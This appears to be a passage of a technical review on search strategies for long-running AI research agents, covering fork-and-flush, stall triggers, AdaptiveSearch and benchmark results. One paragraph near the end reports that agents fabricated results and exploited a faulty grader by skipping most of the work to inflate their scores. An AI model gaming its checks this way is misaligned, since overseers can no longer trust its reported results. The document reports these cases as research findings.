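An uninterrupted run keeps both the files (W) and the conversation (C), and a restart from scratch clears both. A flush clears only the conversation, so the new agent has to work out from the files what the earlier one was doing. Huntley's Ralph loop flushes every round but never forks.

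With a total budget B, the full schedule is:

```
start 4 agents from (empty, empty), each with about 0.06 B
leader = the agent with the highest score

for trigger in 0.33 B, 0.66 B:
    the leader works alone until total spending reaches the trigger
    start 4 agents from (leader's W, empty), each with about 0.06 B
    leader = the agent with the highest score

the leader works alone until total spending reaches B
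return the best version that any agent produced
```

The harness can fork only between episodes, which are stretches of work that end when the agent stops or reaches a token limit, so a round may start somewhat late. Because setup scripts can overwrite the working file, the harness also gives each branch a read-only copy of the best version so far, along with its score. It never shows an agent the remaining budget.

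The loop compares branches only after each has used its whole allowance, about 6 per cent of the budget, whereas Karpathy's loop compares scores after every edit. This gives a new approach that starts out worse time to catch up. If it needs longer than its allowance, it will still lose to a branch that used the same allowance to refine the old approach.

Suppose the total budget is 10,000 credits, which costs about 100 dollars. The following figures are arithmetic from the stated settings, with each branch receiving exactly 6 per cent:

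| Stage | Credits spent | Total so far | Credits spent on the surviving line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening round, 4 × 600 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 600 |
| Leader alone | 900 | 3,300 | 900 |
| Round at 33%, 4 × 600 | 2,400 | 5,700 | 600 |
| Leader alone | 900 | 6,600 | 900 |
| Round at 66%, 4 × 600 | 2,400 | 9,000 | 600 |
| Leader alone | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The three branching rounds use 7,200 of the 10,000 credits, and 5,400 of these go to nine branches that the loop discards. This leaves 4,600 credits for the surviving line, including its share of the branching rounds. That is less than half of the 10,000 a single run would use on one line, but nearly twice the 2,500 that best-of-four would give each of its four runs.

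In the churn loop, with its 50 rounds, the same proportions would give each branch three rounds, compared with one in the earlier pseudocode.

### Older versions of the idea

Cai and colleagues trace the method to "go with the winners", a 1994 scheme for randomised search. Many searchers run at once, and from time to time the software moves those doing badly to the positions of those doing well. When the task is to find a deep leaf in a tree, the time this scheme needs grows only polynomially with the tree's depth and imbalance. With independent restarts, the time can grow exponentially, because each attempt has to get past all the dead ends in a single run.

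Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) applied the same cycle to machine learning in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. They trained a group of networks in parallel with different settings, such as the learning rate. At intervals, they replaced a weak network's weights and settings with those of a better one, changed the settings slightly and continued training. In fork-and-flush, the files correspond to the weights, and clearing the chat corresponds to changing the settings. But clearing the chat creates variety less reliably than randomly changing settings, because a fresh agent may read the files and carry on as before.

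Go-Explore, an algorithm that learned to play difficult Atari games, keeps an archive of the states it has reached, returns directly to one of them, and only then explores. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) argues that earlier algorithms explored badly because they forgot how to reach promising states and because their random moves stopped them from getting back to those states. Fork-and-flush also returns first, since every branch starts from the leader's saved files, but it has no archive. After each round, the loop drops three branches for good, even if one of them was a promising approach that needed more time.

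### Results on thirteen tasks

The main experiment compared fork-and-flush with single runs and best-of-four at the same number of credits. The agent was GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, running GPT-5.5 on the last two tasks in the table and GPT-5.6-terra on the others. These are the mean scores. Higher is better, but each task has its own scale:

| Task | What the agent works on | Single run | Best of four | Fork-and-flush |
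|---|---|---|---|---|
| polyomino | Packing shapes into a small rectangle | 88.56 | 90.73 | 94.41 |
| job-shop | Scheduling jobs on machines | 9.66 | 9.91 | 10.33 |
| AHC014 | Contest problem | 23.71 | 20.66 | 57.46 |
| p150 | Contest problem | 123.47 | 123.47 | 129.74 |
| p171 | Contest problem | 84.26 | 88.88 | 92.79 |
| sphere-pack | Packing spheres into a cube | 43.87 | 43.76 | 44.94 |
| relay-lay | Placing relay stations for many clients | 72.59 | 72.74 | 72.81 |
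| LWE-rec | Breaking 200 encryption puzzles | 155.3 | 141.1 | 144.6 |
| LLM-SQL | Rearranging a table to reuse cached work | 26.90 | 26.93 | 27.04 |
| order-add | Ordering 1,000 items with a hidden cost | 24.60 | 26.23 | 49.52 |
| Borden-inv | Locating a source of groundwater pollution | 64.62 | 76.45 | 85.85 |
| kernel | Speeding up a program on a simulated processor | 120.36 | 122.50 | 135.23 |
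| tinyCIFAR | Making a small but accurate image classifier | 0.429 | 0.560 | 0.572 |

Fork-and-flush had the highest mean on every task except LWE-rec. If it were no better than a single run, it would win at least 12 of 13 comparisons about once in 600 experiments, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the overall result. The results on individual tasks are much less certain because each fork-and-flush mean comes from only five runs, or four on tinyCIFAR. On tinyCIFAR, its lead over best-of-four is only 0.012, and the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.1.

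To average across tasks, Cai and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the worst run on each task counts as 0 and the best as 1. Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for single runs and 0.54 for best-of-four. The 66 per cent improvement they report over single runs is in these rescaled averages. It doesn't mean the solutions were 66 per cent better, because rescaling gives the difference between 72.59 and 72.81 on relay-lay about as much weight as a doubled score on order-add. In the original scores, fork-and-flush was within 7 per cent of the single run on seven tasks and more than twice as high on two.

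Fork-and-flush was also more consistent, with an average standard deviation of 0.16 on the rescaled scores, compared with 0.26 for single runs. For a user who can do only one long run, this may matter more than the gain in the mean. AHC014 is an exception. Its fork-and-flush scores had a standard deviation of 29 around a mean of 57, evidently because some runs still missed the better approach. Across all tasks, fork-and-flush's mean rescaled score of 0.78 was slightly above 0.75, the average for the best single run on each task.

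The researchers chose the schedule after development runs on six of these tasks, so part of the gain on those six could come from tuning. Fork-and-flush had the best mean on six of the other seven tasks, the exception being LWE-rec.

On average, single runs solved 155 of the 200 LWE-rec puzzles and fork-and-flush solved 145. The puzzles come from ten families of increasing difficulty, and each solved puzzle adds a point, so steady work on one line may help more than a change of approach. The low score of best-of-four, which has the shortest lines, fits this explanation. But flushing without forking scored 148.4, also below a single run, even though it used all its credits on one line, so losing the conversation may have done some harm.

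### What forking and flushing contribute

Cai and colleagues also tested each operation by itself on 11 tasks, leaving out kernel and tinyCIFAR because of their cost. In the flush-only version, one agent continues alone but loses its chat context at each scheduled round. In the fork-only version, four branches start from the leader's files and also keep its conversation. These are the rescaled averages and the original scores for seven of the tasks:

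| | Single run | Flush only | Fork only | Fork-and-flush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 11 tasks | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| AHC014 | 23.71 | 23.04 | 24.59 | 57.46 |
| order-add | 24.60 | 40.73 | 30.09 | 49.52 |
| Borden-inv (6,000 credits) | 59.92 | 65.85 | 78.02 | 80.24 |
| polyomino | 88.56 | 85.91 | 90.74 | 94.41 |
| p171 | 84.26 | 79.73 | 86.68 | 92.79 |
| p150 | 123.47 | 160.80 | 128.57 | 129.74 |
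| LWE-rec | 155.3 | 148.4 | 147.0 | 144.6 |

On average, the two operations help about equally, and their combined gain (0.26) is slightly more than the sum of their separate gains (0.22). Forking is safer. It beat the single run on 10 of the 11 tasks, whereas flushing alone did worse than the single run on 5. A flushed agent may misread the files or pursue a weaker idea, and without other branches the loop has no better result to choose.

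One polyomino run shows how the operations can work together. At 71 per cent of the budget, four fresh agents started from the leader's files. Three stayed close to the old approach. The fourth moved to another basin with its first submission, a jump 43 times the median step in a single run. No single run made a step of more than 4.4 times the median after the first quarter of its budget. With the second mapping algorithm, the jump is about ten times the median step, still more than twice the largest step in any single run. The loop selected the fourth branch, which then returned to small refinements and finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs.

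If each flushed agent had a one-in-four chance of finding a new basin, as this example might suggest, a single flush would usually fail, but at least one of four independent branches would succeed 68 per cent of the time. This could explain AHC014, where neither operation helped much by itself but together they more than doubled the score. However, one example isn't enough to estimate the real chance, and the method can also help without an escape from the basin. In some of the runs that Cai and colleagues mapped, all four branches stayed near the fork and the score still rose above the single-run level.

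The most puzzling result is p150, where flushing alone scored 160.80, while fork-and-flush averaged 129.74 and reached only 135.37 in its best run. Perhaps the contest problem suits one long line of work with occasional fresh starts, but then order-add and polyomino might have shown the same pattern. The difference could also be chance, since there were so few runs.

The ablation leaves the effect of the opening round unclear. Choosing the best of four early starts may produce a good part of the gain before any later fork. Testing this would require a version that runs the opening round and then lets the winner work alone to the end. None of the four versions mixes flushed and unflushed branches in a round either, although one branch that kept the leader's conversation would protect a run that was already going well.

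*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) studies both operations in a loop with no fixed schedule. The agent decides when to end its session and hand over to a successor, which starts with an empty context but keeps the tools and a database of all earlier attempts. On average across the experiments, a reset after more than five candidates without progress raised both the chance of a new best score and the size of the improvement. Because the agent chose when to reset, the runs with and without resets may have differed in other ways.

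Their test of parallel agents was less favourable to forking. On a task about scheduling database transactions, four agents with a shared database found good solutions sooner than one agent, but showed no clear advantage for the same money. These agents never dropped weak branches or copied a leader's files. Running several agents at once may therefore not be enough, and most of the benefit of fork-and-flush may come from selection.

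### When independent runs differ

Picking the best of four branches helps only if the branches differ in quality. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four will on average score about one standard deviation above the mean. If all four score the same, forking uses four times as much compute as a single branch and doesn't improve the result.

Cai and colleagues expected the spread to be largest on tasks of intermediate difficulty, where some attempts succeed and others fail. They tested this with MAX-3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets a list of variables to true or false so as to violate as few rules as possible. Adding variables makes it harder. Three small Qwen models tried puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables, between 8 and 32 times for each model and size. The researchers measured each result by:

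`h = (u_random − u_agent) / (u_random − u_reference)`

Here *u* is the number of rules violated by a random guess, the agent or a strong conventional solver. If a random guess violates 750 rules, the agent 400 and the solver 50, then *h* is 350/700, or 0.5, which means the agent has closed half the gap between the random guess and the solver.

Runs varied most when a model's average h was near 0.5 and hardly at all when it was near 0 or 1. Part of this pattern follows from the scale, since an average near either end leaves little room for variation if results can hardly fall below 0 or rise above 1. The experiment therefore supports the claim that runs differ most at the edge of an agent's ability, but it doesn't show that the differences come from separate idea basins.

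Results on the 13 main tasks also suggest that fork-and-flush helps most where single runs vary most. AHC014, tinyCIFAR, Borden-inv and order-add had the widest spread among single runs, relative to their means, and the four largest relative gains. On relay-lay and LLM-SQL, single runs hardly differed and fork-and-flush gained almost nothing. A team could therefore run a few short, independent attempts first and use the schedule only if their results clearly differ.

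### What an equal budget leaves out

Credits measure the text that goes into and out of the model, but not the time that the agent's programs spend running, which makes up most of the hours in these experiments. On LWE-rec and order-add, a single episode can run a solver for up to two days without using any credits, so two methods with equal credits could use very different amounts of computing power. The doubled score on order-add would be less impressive if the branches had also had several times as much solver time. A fairer comparison would limit both credits and solver time.

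The researchers set most budgets at about the point where single runs level off. This suits the question of how to restart a stalled run, but it also makes the single run easier to beat, because its last credits add little. With a smaller budget, the 72 per cent that goes to branching might do more harm.

Single runs do better on some other long tasks. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 or 24 hours to speed up software for training and running AI models. In 135 of 150 runs, the best score still improved in the second half. They also compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter ones at equal processor time, using two newer models on six tasks. The long run did better on all six tasks with GPT-6 Astra and on three with Claude Opus 5.5, which did better with short runs on the other three. The best of four short runs reached 102.6 per cent of the long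 run's performance on the smallest software components but only 77.3 per cent on whole systems, where changes presumably build on one another.

Fork-and-flush loses less of this accumulated work than best-of-four because its later branches inherit the leader's files. But its schedule leaves the surviving line with 46 per cent of the budget, which could make it a poor choice for a task on which long runs keep improving. Infrathon did not test fork-and-flush, so this is a conjecture.

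The graders for most of the 13 tasks always give the same program the same score. The churn loop would instead pick the highest of 12 noisy AUC scores, so it would also need a final test on customers not used earlier.

### Telling a branch to try something different

Fork-and-flush also tested plain instructions. In each of the two later rounds, two of the four branches received an extra paragraph telling the agent to choose a different approach from the current one, avoid small adjustments, and accept a worse score for a while. The other two branches started from the same files without that paragraph.

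Across 178 rounds, the loop chose a branch with the instruction 81 times, or 46 per cent. The expected rate by chance is 50 per cent, and a difference this small could easily arise by chance. Cai and colleagues concluded that the instruction had no measurable effect on which branch won.

The instruction may still have changed what the branches tried. An agent that rebuilds its program from scratch has only 6 per cent of the budget to overtake agents that are refining a good one, so the instruction could have made the search more varied while making those branches less likely to win. Comparing distances on the idea maps for branches with and without the instruction would help show whether the search became more varied.

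Srinivasan and Paragiri were similarly disappointed when they told their agent to borrow mechanisms from other fields. The structured churn loop relies on the same kind of instruction: "Try a different kind of model". This instruction might still help in an ordinary run, where the agent would otherwise keep its old conversation and pursue only one line of work, but it seems to add little when the loop already supplies fresh contexts and several branches.

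### Why the schedule doesn't wait for a stall

It seems wasteful to interrupt a run that is still improving, and Cai and colleagues first used a stall trigger instead. In 15 of 25 such runs across five tasks, the budget ran out before the trigger fired. They give three reasons:

- The cost of a step varies a great deal, by a factor of 6.1 between runs on tinyCIFAR. A limit in credits therefore fires too early in some runs and never in others.
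- Tiny improvements restart the clock. An agent that keeps polishing a weak approach can avoid the trigger for the whole run, although this is the very behaviour the method is meant to correct.
- A longer waiting period, such as 20 per cent of the budget, ignores such noise but delays the first fork until late in the run.

They then tried two fixed schedules. The table shows how far the mean score in these development runs was above or below the single-run mean, with the number of runs in brackets:

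| Task | Stall trigger | One round, at 50% of the budget | Two rounds, at 33% and 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyomino | +7% (1) | +8% (1) | +7% (6) |
| job-shop | +24% (1) | +11% (2) | +19% (2) |
| AHC014 | 0% (3) | +27% (4) | +92% (5) |
| p150 | +7% (4) | +23% (2) | +15% (7) |
| p171 | −4% (4) | +3% (5) | +6% (11) |
| kernel | not tested | +10% (5) | +14% (2) |

Both fixed schedules beat the single run on all six tasks. Two rounds did better than one on four tasks and worse on two, so the exact timing doesn't seem critical, although some of these averages come from only one or two runs. The number of branches is less well tested. Cai and colleagues chose four because more branches would leave less time for each to develop an idea or less budget for further rounds.

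The stall trigger did badly on AHC014 and p171 mainly because it never fired there. Those results show that this detector was badly tuned, but leave open whether forking in response to a stall is worse than forking on a schedule. A better detector might do well, and the next section describes AdaptiveSearch, a system that relies on one.

Separate evidence suggests that a stall is a poor reason to abandon a run. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recorded runs from two benchmarks to calculate what different restart rules would have scored. Restarting after a period without improvement did no better than well-tuned simple methods that used the same agent time. On one benchmark, continuing a run beat a fresh start by 6.2 points out of 100, even after 30 per cent of the budget had passed without progress. A long stall made an improvement in the next step less likely,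 but it didn't make the next improvement smaller. Hu and colleagues likewise found that 51 of their 150 runs set a new best score after going at least a quarter of the budget without a gain.

The restarts that Zheng and colleagues examined began with an empty workspace, discarding all earlier work. A fork keeps that work, so a badly timed fork does much less harm than a badly timed restart. This also makes a fixed schedule tolerable, because when it interrupts a run that was still improving, the new branches at least start from the run's best files.

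## Exploration when progress stalls, and whether variety helps

A stall trigger starts exploration only when progress stalls, so it doesn't interrupt a productive run as a fixed schedule can. Cai and colleagues first tried one for fork-and-flush, but it often never fired. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) had more success with a stall trigger in *FML-bench*. They designed it after comparing six search strategies and finding that a plain greedy loop did almost exactly as well as the most complicated system.

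### Six strategies with the same model and tools

FML-bench has 18 machine learning tasks from ten areas, including fairness, privacy and learning from few labels. Each task supplies working code from a public research project, and the agent tries to improve the code's score. One task is to recognise coloured handwritten digits. The colours are a useful clue in the training images but misleading in the test images, and the supplied code gets 28.7 per cent of the test digits right.

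Agents usually come with their own editors and other tools, so one agent may do better than another for reasons unrelated to its search strategy. Zou and colleagues removed these tools and gave all six agents the same editor and model, GPT-5.4, but kept each agent's method of choosing what to try next. Each run had 100 steps, where a step was one execution of the validation script. Every agent did every task three times, for a total of 324 runs.

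The agents use variants of a few basic strategies. Greedy hill-climbing keeps a single version and accepts a change only if the score rises. Tree search also keeps earlier versions, so it can return to one and try a different continuation. Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, makes altered copies of the promising ones, and retains the best results.

| Agent | How it chooses what to try | Mean improvement |
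|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal of past results | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy hill-climbing (Karpathy's loop) | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search that extends the best version and sometimes repairs a broken one | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search with several separate populations | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | A batch of ideas written at the start, then tested one by one | 0.132 |
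| AIRA | Tree search that weighs a version's average score against how little the search has tried it | 0.132 |

The improvement is measured on hidden test data, as a share of the whole range of possible scores:

`improvement = max(0, (score − baseline) / |best possible − worst possible|)`

On the coloured digits, for example, AI Scientist v2 had a mean improvement of 0.245, raising accuracy from 28.7 to about 53 per cent.

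The top systems nearly tie overall, but their scores differ widely on individual tasks. AI Scientist v2 scored 0.113 on learning from unlabelled images with a method called Barlow Twins, while Autoresearch scored 0.003. Autoresearch scored 0.054 on training an image classifier under a formal privacy guarantee, where AI Scientist v2 never beat the baseline.

### Dense and sparse opportunities

Zou and colleagues explain the tie by how often small changes help. Where opportunities are dense, many small edits raise the score, so a greedy loop can keep improving without using steps on risky ideas. Where they are sparse, most edits fail and progress needs a different approach. A greedy loop then stalls because it discards any new approach that doesn't raise the score immediately.

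They measured density from the runs themselves. A code model, GraphCodeBERT, turns each program into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that programs with similar structure lie close together. The density of a run is then:

`density = sum of improvements / sum of relative distances from the baseline`

Both sums cover only the steps that beat the baseline. Splitting the tasks at the median density gives two groups of nine. The averages below follow from the published score for each task:

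| Agent | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | 0.349 | 0.035 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| AIDE | 0.300 | 0.056 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.239 | 0.062 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.231 | 0.033 |
| AIRA | 0.219 | 0.044 |

The greedy loop leads on the dense tasks and is next to last on the sparse ones, as the explanation predicts. But almost all of the gap between it and AI Scientist v2 on the sparse tasks comes from two of them, the coloured digits and Barlow Twins. On the other seven, the two agents average 0.036 and 0.035.

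The density measure is also a poor test of the explanation. It leaves out every step that failed to beat the baseline, so it can't show how often an edit fails. It mainly reflects the size of the gains, which depends on how much room for improvement the baseline leaves. One sparse task, detecting images unlike the training data, starts at 0.930 out of 1, so no agent could improve it by more than 0.070. A better test would apply many small edits to each baseline before any agent runs and count how many help.

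### How AdaptiveSearch works

If the explanation is right, an agent should start greedily and broaden its search when the gains dry up. Zou and colleagues built one that does this, AdaptiveSearch:

1. The agent works exactly like Autoresearch, while the software records the best validation improvement after each step.
2. From step 51 onwards, the software looks back over a window of W = 50 steps. It calls the search stalled if the average gain per step in this window is 0.0005 or less.
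3. The search then switches permanently to several branches. It opens three branches if more than 30 steps remain, two if 16 to 30 remain and one if 4 to 15 remain. With three or fewer steps left, it doesn't switch.
4. Each branch starts from one of the best programs of the greedy phase. Its first idea must use a different mechanism from those of the other branches, and a change of settings doesn't count.
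5. The branches take turns, one step each. Within a branch, the agent again keeps a change only if it improves that branch's score.
6. If a branch stalls close to the original program, the agent receives guidance to make deeper changes. If it stalls while trying scattered ideas, the guidance is to refine the direction that last worked.

A search that switches at step 51 has 49 steps left, so each of its three branches gets 16 or 17.

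AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208 over the 18 tasks, compared with 0.193 for AI Scientist v2 and 0.192 for Autoresearch. Its lead over Autoresearch comes entirely from the sparse tasks, where it scored 0.071 and Autoresearch scored 0.035. On the dense tasks it scored 0.345, slightly below Autoresearch's score.

### How weak the evidence for the trigger is

With three runs per task, a lead of 0.015 or 0.016 could easily be chance. The spread between runs implies a standard error of about 0.010 for Autoresearch's average and 0.013 for AI Scientist v2's. If AdaptiveSearch varies about as much, its lead over either agent is roughly one standard error of the difference. A single unusual run can also affect an average a lot. On a task where a program must learn new digits without forgetting old ones, AI Scientist v2's best run scored 0.727 and its other two averaged 0.16. If the best run had also scored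 0.16, the agent's average over all 18 tasks would have been about 0.01 lower.

AdaptiveSearch also had two advantages that the other agents lacked. Zou and colleagues designed it after seeing the results on these 18 tasks. It also judges whether a branch is still close to the original program by comparing it with the greatest distance that any of the 324 earlier runs reached on the same task. A fair test would use new tasks.

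The trigger itself may contribute little. It can fire even when a run has gained as much as 0.025 in 50 steps, and many runs on sparse tasks gain less than that. In a task that involves classifying pictures of household and office objects, no run by any of the six original agents improved the test score by more than 0.015. Unless validation scores rose much more, the trigger would always fire there at step 51, the first step at which it can. On such tasks, AdaptiveSearch in effect follows a fixed schedule, switching once at the halfway point. Comparing it with an agent that always switches at step 51 would show how much detecting stalls adds.

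The best strategy depends on how many runs a user can do, so even a reliable average isn't enough to choose one. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary strategies 40 times on each of five tasks. On a task about sending data between cloud regions cheaply, one of the three, EvoX, had the worst expected result from a single run but the best when only the top result of 40 runs was kept. On FML-bench, AIDE trails AI Scientist v2 by 0.015 on average, and keeping the best of each agent's three runs narrows the gap to 0.010 (0.235 against 0.245) without reversing it.

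Oved and colleagues also found no general rule for dividing a budget between more runs and longer ones. On a scheduling task with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 iterations.

### When a stall trigger can work

AdaptiveSearch avoids two of the problems that Cai and colleagues had: steps that use different amounts of the budget, and small gains that reset the stall counter. In FML-bench, each step is one validation run and the budget counts only steps, so a window of 50 steps is always half the budget. In a churn loop with a token budget, steps would again use different amounts.

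Small late gains are common in FML-bench too. Autoresearch reached its best validation score at step 91 on average, but made only about 19 per cent of its total gain in the second half of the run. AdaptiveSearch measures the gain over the whole window, so a few tiny improvements don't delay the switch.

*PINNForge* (2026), which evolves neural networks for solving physics equations, treats the best score as stagnant only if each of the last three generations (batches of candidates) improved it by less than 1 per cent and all three together improved it by less than 2 per cent. The system then runs a special generation to escape stagnation. If this succeeds, for instance by beating the old best score by at least 2 per cent, the system resumes normal search and resets its stagnation record.

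AdaptiveSearch, by contrast, never returns to normal search after it switches, so if one of three branches finds a productive direction, that branch still gets only every third step. *ExpEvolve* (2026) describes a fully reversible trigger. During a plateau, the system gives the model the combination of ideas the search is stuck on and makes its choices more random, then undoes both changes as soon as the best score improves. This returns the budget to refinement quickly, but a small improvement to the old approach could also end exploration before a new approach has had time to develop.

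A system can also respond differently depending on whether one branch or the whole search has stalled. In *MLEvolve* (2026), when a single branch stops improving, the system first builds on that branch's own history, and later in the run can also borrow from other branches. When the best overall score stops improving, it combines several branches.

Some exploration methods run on a schedule and need no trigger. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports that an agent became more cautious after failures, which suggests that it was least inclined to explore when it most needed to. The paper proposes that every *k*-th idea must use a mechanism the agent has not tried, even if it seems unlikely to work. It also suggests keeping a few parallel champions with different designs. The paper presents these ideas as hypotheses from one long run.

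### The case for variety

All of these methods are based on the assumption that trying more kinds of solution leads to better results. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested this in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* by analysing 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, using agents that combined six language models with two harness designs. MLE-bench consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions, and an agent wins a medal if its score would have placed high enough among the human entrants.

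These agents begin each task by drafting up to five solutions. The researchers recorded which kind of machine learning model each draft planned to use and measured the variety by its entropy:

`H = − Σ p log₂ p`

Here *p* is the share of drafts that use a given kind of model. H is 0 if every draft uses boosted trees and 4 if 16 kinds are equally common. Agents with higher entropy won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57.

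One weakness of this correlation is that its entropy values must pool drafts from many tasks, since five drafts can have an entropy of at most 2.32 and the study's values run from about 2.5 to 4.5. An agent could therefore score high by using image models for images and tree models for tables, without trying alternatives on any one task. The researchers avoided this problem by counting the kinds of model among the first drafts for each task, and that count also correlates with medals. Agents with the three stronger language models averaged 3.5 kinds, and those with the three weaker ones averaged 2.8.

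Those averages point to the other weakness, which is that a better language model may produce both more varied ideas and better code. Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with a single model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the tasks, ten times each. The usual prompts show the agent its earlier drafts, ask for variety and request a simple first idea followed by more complex ones. The altered prompts drop the last two parts and ask for ideas similar to the earlier drafts. With the usual prompts, agents used at most two kinds of model on about 40 per cent of tasks. With the altered ones, this rose to about 70 per cent, and results got worse:

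| | Usual prompts | Prompts for similar ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Medals, greedy search | 45.5% | 38.6% |
| Medals, tree search | 47.0% | 38.6% |
| Valid submissions, greedy search | 98% | 92% |
| Valid submissions, tree search | 98% | 90% |

About half of the lost medals come from two competitions in which a program turns written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas repeatedly tried to use T5, a language model for such conversions, and ran out of time. Agents with the usual prompts sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other kinds of solution to fall back on. In these tasks, variety helped when an agent could not carry out one of its ideas.

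The experiment is better evidence than the correlation, but it shows that suppressing variety does harm, which doesn't establish that adding more helps. The altered prompts also removed the request for increasingly complex ideas, which could have lowered scores by itself. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in the model's output, left the medal rate between 44 and 46 per cent. This is consistent with the fork-and-flush result, in which branches told to try something different won no more often than the others.

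DeepSeek R1 dates from early 2025. Newer models are much better at getting difficult code to run, so they may need this insurance less.

### Why FML-bench found no benefit

In FML-bench, the variety of an agent's programs had almost no relation to its results. Zou and colleagues grouped the programs in each run by the similarity of their embeddings, which typically gave three to seven groups. They measured variety as the number of groups divided by the number of valid steps. The rank correlation between this measure and the final improvement was 0.012.

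The two studies differ in nearly everything they measured:

| | MLE-bench agents | FML-bench agents |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as different | The kind of model in the plan | The structure of the whole program |
| Which attempts count | The first drafts, up to five | Every valid step |
| Starting point | No solution | A working program |
| What varies | Six language models and two harnesses | Six strategies with one language model |
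| Unit of comparison | An agent's results on all tasks together | One run on one task |
| Did researchers change the variety? | Yes, in a separate experiment | No |

Both findings can be true. An agent in MLE-bench starts with no solution, so if all its early ideas fail, it has nothing to submit. An agent in FML-bench starts with a program that runs, so it has less need for variety to protect against failure. Variety may also be more useful in the first few drafts than throughout, since later variety can use up steps that the agent could spend refining a good approach.

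The FML-bench result is also too weak to rule out a benefit. The correlation pools all 18 tasks, and scores depend much more on the task than on the agent. Every agent averaged at least 0.79 on making a language model forget selected facts and at most 0.014 on the pictures of household and office objects. These differences could hide a modest benefit of variety within each task. Ranking the runs separately for each task would be a better test.

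Zou and colleagues suggest that going far from the original program in a few directions matters more than trying many kinds of program. Improvement had a correlation of 0.115 with the greatest distance a run reached and −0.140 with a measure of how many directions it explored. Both correlations are statistically significant on their own, but the study tested twelve measures, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Neither is significant within the dense tasks or the sparse tasks alone.

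Early progress was the most useful predictor of final improvement. Runs that beat the baseline sooner tended to improve more by the end, with a correlation of −0.291 between the number of the first successful step and the final improvement. Part of this correlation comes from easy tasks, where runs succeed early and often. Among the sparse tasks it is close to zero (0.017), so a slow start on a hard task is not a good reason to abandon the run.

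For the churn loop, the evidence best supports variety at the beginning. The agent could try boosted trees, a linear model and a neural network before refining any of them. This takes a few rounds but protects against a first choice that the agent can't get to work.

### Search strategies and new ideas

A harness can change how varied an agent's ideas are. When both harnesses used OpenAI's o3, AIDE proposed boosted trees or one common type of image network in 70 per cent of its first drafts, while a similar share of the first drafts from a greedy version of AIRA was spread across four kinds of model. *Heuresis* (2026) examines whether using the harness to control variety also leads to better ideas.

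The study compares six search strategies over 3,222 scored runs, which cover language model training, reinforcement learning and making models forget data. One strategy is greedy and another is evolutionary. MAP-Elites and Go-Explore keep archives, and the MAP-Elites archive is a grid that holds the best program of each type. Curiosity and Omni are designed to diverge from what the search has already found.

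The strategies affected the quality, variety and novelty of the ideas, but none improved on the best available combinations of quality and novelty. No idea in any scored run was rated "Original". Only a few had at most a minor similarity to earlier work, and only one of those ranked in the top ten for quality. A strategy that produces more unusual ideas may therefore trade higher scores for novelty.

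This matters little for the churn loop, because a well-known kind of model can still be an improvement if the agent has not yet tried it. It matters more for a research team that hopes exploration will produce discoveries.

A broader search also finds more ways to cheat, so a loop that explores more depends more on its acceptance gate. *Heuresis* reports 40 confirmed fabrications in 1,628 scored runs. In Oved and colleagues' experiments, two of 40 runs of one strategy exploited a faulty check on a task about scheduling database transactions. The best program from those runs scheduled one transaction out of every hundred, skipped the rest, and got more than four times any earlier score. Someone who ran that strategy only once would probably have missed the flaw.

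### Architecture search or parameter tuning

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) argues from a record of 10,469 experiments that agents left to themselves do more than adjust numerical settings. Over 27 days, agents running Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed models to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. They chose among backbones (the large pretrained networks that turn video frames into features), encoders for combining the frames, and many training settings.

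Li measured how much of the variation in scores was due to architecture, meaning the combination of backbone and encoder. Architecture accounted for 94 per cent of the variation, but only 50 per cent when each combination contributed the same number of experiments. Most of the effect comes from the backbone. Among experiments with the best backbone, V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5 per cent of the variation.

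These percentages show which choices affected the score, not how the agents spent their time. Architecture could get a large share even if the agents ran a thousand experiments on learning rates and only a few with a very poor backbone. The search history is more direct evidence. For about ten days the agents used backbones designed for still images. They then tried V-JEPA 2, which was trained on video, and moved much of the work to it within days. Later they combined features from three backbones, which the original design space did not include, and one such model reached tenth place.

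Some of the agents' exploration was scheduled by their prompts, which contained diversity budgets that periodically made them try other configurations. The variety of configurations fell sharply as the agents converged on V-JEPA 2, then later rose above its earlier peak. All of the top 100 results still used V-JEPA 2 at the end, so the renewed search found no replacement for it. Li did not run the agents without the diversity budgets, so their effect is unknown.

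Li also compares the agents with random choice. After 50 experiments, the best score was 0.985 for the agents and 0.965 for random configurations. But the agents' 50 experiments are counted from the last major bug fix, when they could already draw on more than 7,000 earlier experiments. These scores are also hard to reconcile with the paper's headline result, a best score of 0.9245.

Similar bugs could affect any long search. For much of the campaign, the software evaluated models on contaminated test data, ignored the agents' choice of loss function (the quantity a model minimises in training) and replaced their choice of pooling with a fixed method. Until a human found the faults, the agents kept proposing variations of settings that had no effect. A diagnostic gate that changed one setting at a time and checked whether the program's behaviour changed could have caught the ignored settings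 much earlier.

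## Rules for when to stop

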